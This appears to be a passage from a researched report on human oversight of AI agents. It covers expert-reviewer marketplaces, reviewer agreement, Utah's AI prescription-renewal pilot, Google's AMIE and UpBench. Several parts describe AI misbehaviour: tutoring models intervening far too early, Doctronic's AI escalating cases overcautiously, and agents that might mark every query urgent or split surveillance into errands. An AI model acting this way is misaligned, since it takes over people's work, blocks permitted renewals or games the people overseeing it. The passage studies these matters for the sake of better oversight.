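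The agent asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, but that user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agent had none. The improvement therefore can't all come from well-timed questions. The agent still failed on almost half the tasks, so it may have missed many chances to ask.

In Shao and colleagues' Collaborative Gym, working with a simulated user made the agent less likely to finish. With GPT-4o, the best collaborative agent completed 73.5% of travel plans within 30 steps, compared with 87.3% for the agent alone. Its completed plans scored higher, averaging 0.67 out of 1 against 0.59. But if unfinished plans count as zero, the collaborative agent averages 0.49 and the agent alone 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the collaborative agent scores higher even on this measure, 0.64 to 0.57.

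Real people finished every task because they kept the work moving when the agent stalled. Simulated sessions failed in similar ways, but more of them had communication problems (80%, compared with 65% of sessions with real people). Simulated users therefore seem useful for finding faults in an agent, but less useful for predicting how often people will finish their tasks.

### Helpers that step in too early

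When a person takes over a step, the agent can also interrupt the person. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied such interruptions in tutoring in *AI Assistants Overassist*. A small language model played a student working through 1,500 mathematics problems, code debugging tasks and brain teasers. Four larger models acted as teachers, seeing the student's reasoning a few words at a time and able to step in once.

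The teacher models stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. About a quarter of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

The models did much better when they were given the student's whole attempt and told whether the answer was right. With this information, they stepped in on 54% of problems, but on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. The improvement suggests that they had trouble judging unfinished work.

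Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. These people stepped in later and less often than the models, and were more likely to give a hint than the full solution. The students were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how much early help would harm a real learner.

Refund clerks aren't students, but a retailer might have them price a half-set before they see the agent's figure. An agent that offered help after they entered the first digit would defeat the purpose of that step, even if it had spotted a real mistake.

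## Finding and organising expert reviewers

To staff an approval step, the retailer has to find people who can judge a refund, check their competence, and employ enough of them that a three-minute decision doesn't wait until the next day.

### Where reviewers come from

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own user | Already there, and knows what they wanted | May gain from approval or lack expertise | Customer confirms which grinder broke |
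| In-house queue | Knows the policy and can open the records | Needs enough staff for busy hours | Clerk prices half a set |
| Contracted specialists | The retailer can check their qualifications in advance | Slower to arrange and usually dearer | Lawyer advises on a customer's injury claim |
| Marketplace | Many skills and places at short notice | A stranger who has never seen the retailer's policy | Someone photographs a damaged delivery |

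Asking the user takes very little software. Claude Marketplaces' *Ask Human* describes a tool that writes the agent's question to a file and waits for the user to replace the word "PENDING" with an answer. An in-house queue also has to get each question to the right person. In *Human Expert Feedback*, from a Harvard project called ToolUniverse that gives agents scientific tools, the agent submits its question with a specialty, such as cardiology, and a priority. The retailer would do better to set the priority itself, because an agent that marks everything urgent could get its questions answered before more pressing ones.

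Marketplaces that an agent can call as a tool are fairly new. Pearl's *Bridge your AI agents to human Experts—fast* (2025) advertised access to lawyers, doctors and mechanics through one. Tendem, a service from the data company Toloka, works more like an agency. It scopes the task, quotes a price and returns the finished files to the chat. Agents also try to hire people through ordinary freelance sites. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), the chief executive said that clients' agents had begun posting job ads on Upwork, without much success so far.

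Buyers of expert review services should check that a person will answer. HumanChain offers agents "human expert guidance", but a language model replies if no human is online. A buyer who didn't notice this could log a second model's opinion as an expert review.

### Humwork: experts for agents that are stuck

Humwork is a San Francisco startup that connects agents to engineers, lawyers, designers and other professionals. The agent sends the field, a few keywords and a description of the problem, then exchanges messages with an expert. According to the launch text in Y Combinator's *Humwork*, the expert talks to the agent, not its user. Once the agent has an answer, it closes the session and rates the expert from 1 to 5.

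In its instructions, Humwork tells agents to call the service after three failed approaches, or before a decision that would be hard to reverse. It charges $60 an hour in ten-minute blocks, with a $10 minimum, although an example in the same instructions shows an $8 charge for eight minutes.

At its launch in April 2026, Humwork reported more than 1,000 experts, 2,858 resolved questions and an 87% resolution rate, according to TestingCatalog's *Humwork A2P marketplace connects AI agents with experts*. It is unclear from the article who decided whether a question was resolved. If the agents did, the rate is weak evidence, because an agent that couldn't solve a problem is unlikely to judge an expert's solution reliably. Humwork advertises a match in under 30 seconds, but the average first reply took up to two minutes.

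Humwork still had only two people in August 2026, when its job advertisement *Founding Engineer* listed connections to Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT and other products. The advertisement says that an AI model summarises the problem for the expert. This could defeat the purpose of asking an expert, because the summary may omit something the agent overlooked, such as the fact that the grinder was part of a set. The expert should therefore also get the original order.

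Humwork would be poor value for ordinary refunds. A flagged case has a 14% chance of a $150 error, so an expert who caught every error would save $21 per case, or $11 after the $10 fee. The retailer's own clerk, who catches 60% of errors and costs $2 a review, saves $10.60 per case after that cost. Humwork's expert would have to catch more than 98% of errors to do better, without knowing how the retailer prices sets. An injury claim that depends on a point of law is a more plausible use.

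### One request through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents can hire people, mainly for tasks that software can't do. For example, if a café reports that all 40 of the $75 grinders it ordered arrived crushed, the retailer's agent could hire someone to inspect them before the retailer refunds the $3,000.

The agent starts with a brief. In the guide to RentAHuman's connection for agents, a request to a particular worker includes a description, a price, a deadline and completion criteria. "One photo of each grinder with its serial number visible, and one of every carton" is a better criterion than "Photograph the damage" because the retailer can check whether it has been met.

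To find a worker, the agent can search profiles and message someone directly, or post a public listing (a "bounty") and choose among the applicants. A client with a standard account then pays RentAHuman, which holds the money in escrow until the job is over. Clients with enterprise accounts pay after confirming that the job is complete.

The worker visits the café and uploads the photos as proof. The agent, or a person at the retailer, compares them with the criteria and releases the money. If nobody acts, the worker gets paid automatically two days after the deadline. The retailer can stop this by opening a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator at RentAHuman decides. Meanwhile, the photos go into the refund case, and a clerk decides whether to pay the $3,000.

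Automatic payment protects the worker from a client who disappears, but a paid job doesn't prove that anyone checked the photos. The retailer therefore needs its own record of who examined the photos and what they concluded. Even good photos would show only that the grinders are crushed, not whether the damage happened in the delivery van or the café's storeroom.

An agent can register with RentAHuman without a human operator, using a name and an email address. The retailer should require approval for hiring, as it does for refunds, because each request costs money and may give a stranger a customer's address.

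### Registered people and paid work

RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of paid jobs. The nearest figure is in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), which quotes a co-founder as saying in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. More than 590,000 people were registered at the time, so even if each job went to a different person, only about 1% of them had completed one.

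Counts of listings can also mislead. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) collected 303 public postings, while the home page claimed 12,049 bounties. These postings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the home page figure was probably the number of places. One posting for 500 people to follow a social media account would count as 500 bounties. Becher's figure of 11,300 active bounties may have the same problem.

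Of the 303 postings, 168 were open, 50 were cancelled, 37 were completed, and the rest had filled some or all of their places. But 35 of the 37 "completed" postings recorded no places filled. Posters can close a listing themselves, so the label doesn't show that anyone did the job or got paid.

Mehta and Deshkumar's best-known result is that 99 postings (32.7%) came through a programming interface or an MCP connection. The share written by AI agents could be lower, since a person can also post through a programming interface or direct an agent that uses MCP, or higher, since an automated browser would look like a person using the website. Some of the 99 look automated, such as the 20 listings that one account posted, typically 28 seconds apart. RentAHuman labelled the poster as human in all 99 cases, so its labels don't help to tell agents from people.

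A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found fewer listings with an agent's label. It examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Only 72 carried an agent or bot label, under 20 names, and posters had already cancelled 404. Some physical action was required in 48.5% of the listings. In the February sample, 91.7% of postings allowed remote work, though a remote task can still be physical, such as filming one's own kitchen.

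RentAHuman now also sells user testing, design comparisons and data collection. The company had three people in August 2026, and its Y Combinator profile, *RentAHuman*, mentions collecting data for AI and robotics firms. The marketplace may be useful to a business that needs someone to check a delivery in person, but there is little sign yet that it is a dependable source of expert reviewers.

### Getting reliable judgements

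A profile or professional title doesn't show that someone can price half a set. Humwork says it checks identity, assesses skills and tests experts in their field. The retailer should add its own test, using perhaps 50 closed refunds whose correct amounts it knows. Once reviewers start, it should keep testing them by planting errors in the cases they review.

The retailer should also keep reviewers independent of anyone who gains from an approval. Marketplaces make this harder because the same agent may choose the reviewer, release the payment and give the rating. A reviewer who hopes for more work then has a reason to agree with the agent. To avoid this, the retailer can assign reviewers itself and pay them the same whether they approve or reject.

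Hard cases should have two reviewers who can't see each other's answers, and a third person to settle disagreements. YeckehZaare's audit is a good model. Two newly recruited coders first tried out the written instructions, which exposed missing definitions. They then labelled all 981 records separately, and a third coder decided 873 of them. The third coder probably handled more records than necessary, since the first two had already agreed on everything in 539 of those cases, and the third changed the score in only four of these. The retailer could send the third person just the disagreements and a small sample of the rest.

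The definitions mattered more. In an earlier round of coding, proof of location was confused with having to go somewhere, and the share of listings coded as having location proof was about a quarter. With clearer instructions, it was about a tenth.

A second review can pay for itself. After one review, a flagged refund still has a 5.6% chance of containing an error the reviewer missed, so missed errors cost an average of $8.40 per flagged refund. A second $2 review is worthwhile if it catches more than 24% of those errors, before counting the cost of settling disagreements. A second reviewer as good as the first should easily catch that many, unless both learned the same wrong pricing rule.

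### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 refunds. Each rejects 10, but they reject only 5 of the same ones.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer rejects | 5 | 5 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 refunds, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Most refunds are fine, so two people who each rejected one in ten at random would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for 82% agreement.

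Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second reviewer had approved every refund while the first still rejected 10, they would again have agreed on 90, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa can also reveal mistakes in published figures. Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 for whether a posting raised a security concern, but they also report 24 disagreements in 303 postings, which limits kappa to about 0.84. Since about 17% of the postings raised a concern, the actual kappa was probably nearer 0.72. That is still decent agreement, and the count of 99 postings doesn't depend on kappa.

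High agreement doesn't mean the reviewers are right. Two clerks who always split a set's price equally would have a perfect kappa on half-sets but underpay every customer with a broken grinder. A low kappa is often more useful, because the retailer can read the disputed cases. If most of them are half-sets, a pricing rule would help more than new clerks.

### How many reviewers, and how long the queue

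If each reviewer has 6 productive hours in a shift after breaks, training and messages, the retailer needs nine reviewers to cover all 1,000 cases, which take 50 hours, or 8.3 shifts. It needs two to cover the 200 flagged cases, which take 10 hours, or 1.7 shifts.

Two reviewers with 12 productive hours between them can still fall behind on 10 hours of work, because refunds arrive unevenly and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't use that time for a rush at noon. As the spare time shrinks, each rush takes longer to clear, until the next one starts before the last has finished.

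A standard queueing formula shows how quickly this happens. With two reviewers, the average wait is 3 minutes × *u*² ÷ (1 − *u*²), where *u* is the share of their time spent reviewing. The formula assumes cases arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others.

| Flagged cases a day | Reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 160 | 67% | 2 minutes |
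| 200 | 83% | 7 minutes |
| 220 | 92% | 16 minutes |
| 230 | 96% | 34 minutes |
| 240 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 200 to 230 cases a day adds 15% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. A slightly more cautious risk score could add that many cases overnight. The wait could also grow this much if the retailer slows reviews by adding a step that makes clerks think first. If one of the two reviewers is ill on a day with 200 cases, the other can handle only 120, leaving 80 at the end of the day.

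Waits are shorter with a large team. Nine reviewers handling all 1,000 cases would be busy 93% of the time, but the average wait would be only about 3 minutes because one of the nine is usually about to finish. Marketplaces have this advantage too, at least in fields where many experts are online. A small retailer can get some of the same benefit by training other staff to help when the queue passes a set length.

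Two full-time reviewers would also see 100 cases each, twice the tentative limit suggested earlier, which is another reason to split the work among four part-time reviewers.

### Pay and working conditions

The retailer's $2 for three minutes comes to $40 an hour, close to the average of $37 that YeckehZaare paid the three coders. But paying $2 per case would reward haste, since a clerk who spent one minute on each would earn $120 an hour. Hourly pay removes that incentive. It also pays clerks when the queue is empty, and the retailer needs them available then to keep waits short.

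Gig workers often wait for work without pay. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days. Either Mehta or Deshkumar followed an Instagram page to apply for one posting and sent a screenshot with the application. Nobody accepted it, so the poster got the follow for free. The median advertised price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, but that is a poor guide to earnings if much of the work goes unpaid.

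Having to prove they did the work can also burden workers. YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings asked for photos, 31% for proof of identity and 24% for the use of a personal account. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. Even so, an agent loses nothing by demanding extra proof, so the retailer would be sensible to limit what its agent may ask for.

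### Keeping customers' information private

An outside expert judging a half-set needs the prices of the grinder and kettle and the wording of the policy, but not the customer's name, address or card number. Humwork removes personal data automatically, according to TestingCatalog, but the company also instructs agents never to paste passwords or real users' data into the chat. The retailer's software should remove these details before sending anything outside the company, because automatic removal can miss a name in the middle of a complaint.

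Physical tasks are harder to anonymise. Whoever photographs the café's grinders has to know where the café is, so the retailer should get the café's permission first. When reviewers need sensitive records to judge a case, employees or contractors bound by a confidentiality agreement are safer than marketplace reviewers.

### Who is liable for a reviewer's mistake

If a reviewer wrongly approves the $3,000 refund, the retailer loses the money and may struggle to recover any of it from a marketplace. Under OpenTrain's *Terms of Service*, the platform normally isn't a party to the contract, and only clients and workers are responsible for performance and deliverables. MB Skydis' *Terms of Service*, for a marketplace where automated blockchain contracts handle payment, disclaim liability for the quality, completeness and timeliness of work. The retailer would have to pursue the reviewer, who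 earned a few dollars from the job and may live abroad. Where a mistake could cost far more than the fee, it makes sense to use a specialist with a written duty of care and professional insurance.

The agent can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary, argues that the contract must belong to the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform, and that the law hasn't settled which. It also describes an agent splitting the surveillance of one person into small errands for different workers, none of whom could see the purpose. A retailer can reduce this uncertainty by naming itself as the client and telling workers what the task is for.

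Platforms usually classify workers as independent contractors. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* does so, and the terms of HumanSignal, a data-labelling company, make workers bear the liability for correct classification. Courts don't always accept the label. The JURIST commentary cites the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, though an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that the more exactly software dictates a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. For the retailer, a detailed checklist and a three-minute target may make outside reviews more consistent but also make the reviewers look more like employees.

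## Expert validation in medicine and freelance work

A refund clerk can check an agent's work against the retailer's policy. Doctors and skilled freelancers rely more on professional judgement, so it is harder to tell whether they caught what they should have. This difficulty applies to a prescription pilot in Utah, a Google study of medical consultations, and a test of AI agents on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

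### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an agreement under a state programme that temporarily waives specific rules for companies testing AI. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

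The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician, for example when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

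The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In each of the first two phases, the reviewer has to judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the system took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. This involves much more than approving or rejecting. But from phase two onward, the patient may already be taking the pills when a physician finds a mistake.

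Reports of the 250 threshold differ. The agreement sets it at 250 patients, but *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The difference matters because the agreement's drug list has at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. Spread evenly, 250 patients would give fewer than 30 per group, and the real split would be less even because the list has dozens of heart and blood pressure drugs but only a handful that prevent clots. A rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 reviews and test the rarer groups properly, though even 250 clean cases could miss an uncommon error.

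### Which drugs are on the list

The list has about 190 common drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). According to Becker's, it also excludes drugs for pain management and ADHD, although ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen are on the list.

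The laboratory exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the office cites in the same memo as an example of a drug for which recent kidney results are relevant. The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several drugs it kept. For example, before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding and planned procedures, and send the patient to a physician if they answered yes to any question.

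Baum and Laux expect limits like these to hold up better than case-by-case review. A physician working through a long queue might miss a dangerous flecainide renewal, but nobody has to catch it if the system can't renew the drug.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

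For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or care |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

Overall, the physicians and the AI agreed on about 85% of requests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61, a respectable result but less impressive than the 91% figure.

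The state seems comfortable with the 87 overcautious escalations. Overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to the data sheet quoted by TechTarget. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 65 disputed renewals deserve more attention because such renewals would normally go straight to the pharmacy in a later phase.

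Doctronic had a second physician review the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. This implies that the second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the second reviews.

The 97% figure is very weak evidence that the system is safe. The second review could only raise the score, because it covered just the renewals that the first physician had questioned. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, without reading them, about 99% of renewals would get at least one approval.

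The figures also come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, states that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To test this properly, two physicians would have to review the same ordinary cases separately, including those the first physician approved.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

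A decision is accurate if it was right for the patient. A physician and an AI can both reach the same wrong decision, so their agreement does not prove accuracy.

The 91% agreement figure doesn't show how many unsafe renewals the physicians catch. Suppose nine of every 100 recommended renewals are unsafe. The physicians would agree with 91% of the recommendations whether they questioned exactly those nine, catching every unsafe renewal, or approved all nine and questioned nine safe ones, catching none. Measuring the catch rate therefore requires another way to find out which renewals were unsafe.

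Physicians may share the AI's mistakes partly because they can see its recommendation, which may anchor their judgement. But hiding the recommendation would not be enough, because the physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered. For example, a patient on metformin may feel well, answer every question honestly and collect their pills on time even though their kidney function has declined since their last appointment. Neither the AI nor a careful physician reading the same answers would find a problem. A recent blood test would reveal the decline, but a record of prescriptions doesn't include blood tests.

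The Utah office acknowledges this gap in its memo. A full health record may show laboratory trends, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and notes from a hospital stay, and the office accepts that these matter most for chronic conditions, which the pilot treats. But it argues that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation.

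That is a fair defence of the pilot against comparison with an idealised doctor's appointment. But it also weakens the agreement rate as evidence, because a physician who approves refills with little information is a poor standard for accuracy. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or have a free video appointment, and record why some decline. It decided against making either compulsory because many people have no regular doctor.

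Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. These figures again measure agreement with clinicians, and an urgent-care consultation is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

Evidence of harm or benefit would help more. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust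 evidence of benefits. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the state also plans to track safety outcomes and whether patients keep taking their medicine.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

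State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician still approved every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They pointed out that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

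The reply addresses the immediate danger reasonably well but the board's main argument less well. If physicians approve renewals using only what the AI collected, their approval may not be the fresh assessment the board had in mind. The reply also depends on phase one, while the board objected to a programme designed to move beyond that phase. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

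The Utah Medical Board voted unanimously in May to ratify its letter, though two of the members present explained why they had not signed it (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The chair, Alan Smith, argued that the AI's interpretation could only be as good as the information it received, and that patients leave things out, sometimes deliberately. This is probably the strongest version of the objection, because it applies to the reviewing physician too. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

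Accountability was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Utah office proposed deleting the clause. In the original agreement, the state had promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if they had no direct contact with the patient, so they risked less by approving a renewal carelessly.

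### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after launch. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every recommended renewal. By then the state had begun an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and set up a working group with the board.

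The agreement requires physicians to review every phase-two renewal decision after it is made, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample.

Utah has approved more pilots, including one for acne and one for physical therapy after childbirth, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A third, from August AI, will also renew prescriptions. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, it starts with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148 and has clearer liability terms and outside evaluators. These changes address several criticisms of the Doctronic pilot, but the basic plan is the same. Licensed prescribers review refills before patients receive them, then move to reviewing them afterwards, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With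 New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google's researchers tested a more demanding task, in which the AI interviews a patient with a new complaint and a physician makes the decision later. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE.

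Guardrailed AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give the patient individual medical advice. One part of the system conducts the conversation, and another checks each reply for anything that amounts to a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. After the conversation, the system writes a structured medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews and edits all of this on a screen built for the purpose, then decides what to tell the patient. Because the review happens after the interview, the patient and physician don't have to be online at the same time.

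The researchers compared the system with two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and typed their answers. In every group, a separate physician reviewed the resulting notes. The raters did not know who had conducted each interview.

Guardrailed AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan. The final decisions after the physician's review were also better when the AI had done the interview. Reviewing its work took less time than a full physician consultation had in Google's earlier research, though differences in cases or procedures between the studies may account for part of the saving.

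The human groups were also at a disadvantage because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text, withhold all advice and then write up the case for someone else to decide. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study is good evidence that this division of work is possible, but weaker evidence that an AI interviewer would beat clinicians working in their usual way.

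*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) later tested AMIE in a real clinic, where 100 adults chatted with it in the days before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The final diagnosis, taken from the clinic's records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its first three in 75%. Blinded raters found no clear difference between AMIE and the clinic's providers in the overall quality of their diagnoses, but the providers' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

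This study comes closer to measuring accuracy than the Utah data, because the later records contain information that AMIE did not gather. But those records aren't completely independent of AMIE, since the providers had read its output before seeing the patient. The study had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. A supervisor also watched each conversation, so the study didn't test the labour saving that makes delayed review attractive.

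### UpBench

*UpBench* (2025), by Upwork's researchers, tests whether expert comments help agents finish freelance work. It uses more than 300 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork. Experienced freelancers broke each job into specific acceptance criteria. An agent attempted the job, and a freelancer marked its work against each criterion and explained what was wrong. The agent then used those comments to try again.

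The comments raised completion rates considerably. These are three of the results that Upwork reported:

| Model and type of work | Alone | After expert comments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data science and analytics | 64% | 93% | 29 points |
| GPT-5, engineering and architecture | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sales and marketing | 17% | 31% | 14 points |

The results suggest that expert review helps most when the agent is already close to producing usable work. With expert comments, agents fixed about four fifths of the failed jobs in data science. In sales and marketing, they fixed about a sixth, and more than two thirds of all jobs still had no usable result. However, the table shows different models on different work, so either could explain the gap.

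Some of the gain may come just from having a second attempt. The agent also learns from the comments which criteria it failed, and the next attempt is judged on the same criteria. This is realistic, because a client who asks for a revision does much the same. But it means a higher score doesn't show that the agent would do better on a new job. Whether developers can use such comments to train a better agent is a separate question.

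Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents work best with human experts. It also chose the jobs, which were simple, well defined and priced below $500. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on its marketplace, and choosing them probably made the agents look better than a typical sample would have. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would need less help with jobs this simple.

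The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers 240 freelance projects, most of them larger and more varied than Upwork's. Reviewers compared each agent's output with a human professional's work from the same brief and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. The agents received no expert comments, but the difficulty of the projects probably explains more of the difference from *UpBench*'s results.

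### What each expert could judge alone

| | Doctronic's reviewers | Guardrailed AMIE's reviewers | UpBench's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The recommendation and the information that the AI gathered | The conversation and the AI's draft note, plan and message | The client's brief and the finished work |
| What they lack | Often, recent test results and other doctors' notes | Any contact with the patient | The client's unstated preferences |
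| Standard for a right answer | The physician's own opinion | The diagnosis written into each scenario, and blinded ratings | Written acceptance criteria |
| Could they judge independently? | Only within what the AI asked | Partly, by checking the note against the conversation | Mostly, because the work itself is in front of them |

The freelancers are in the best position to catch errors, since they can recalculate a spreadsheet without knowing how the agent built it. AMIE's reviewers can catch a note that misreports what the patient said, but if AMIE never asked about chest pain, they have to notice that the question is missing. Doctronic's reviewers have the same problem, and the patient may not know the missing fact either.

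The retailer can avoid this more easily because its clerks can open the original order and see the set that the agent overlooked. Utah's evaluators could come closer to that by taking a random sample of renewals, including ones that the first physician approved. A physician from outside the company would read each patient's full medical record and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Patients without an accessible record would need an appointment or a blood test. Doing this for every renewal would be slow and expensive, but evaluators would learn more about accuracy from a few hundred such cases than from thousands of agreements based on the AI's own questions.

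## Collecting feedback and using it to improve the agent

When a clerk changes the grinder refund from $45 to $56.25, one customer gets the right amount. Unless the retailer uses that correction to improve the agent, the agent will also split the next set's price equally, and another clerk will have to catch the error.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | Cost | What to store with it |
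|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether someone liked the result, but not why | Seconds, though few people bother | Who gave it, and what they had seen |
| Choice between two outputs | Which is better, but not whether either is right | Reading both | Both outputs, their order on the screen, and how strong the preference was |
| Edit | What was wrong and what should replace it | Little, if the person has to fix the output anyway | The versions before and after |
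| Approval or rejection | Whether the person let the action go ahead | Nothing beyond the review | What the screen showed, the reading time, and why the case went to a person |
| Written reason | Why the person decided as they did | Perhaps a minute of typing | The policy or record behind the reason |
| Expert scoring guide | Which requirements the output met | The most, because experts have to write the guide and apply it | The guide's version, with a score and comment for each requirement |
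| Intervention record | The point where the agent went wrong | Little, if the software logs it | Everything the agent could see at that point, and the correction |

The approval log already holds some of this, but each record also needs the eventual outcome, such as a customer disputing the refund.

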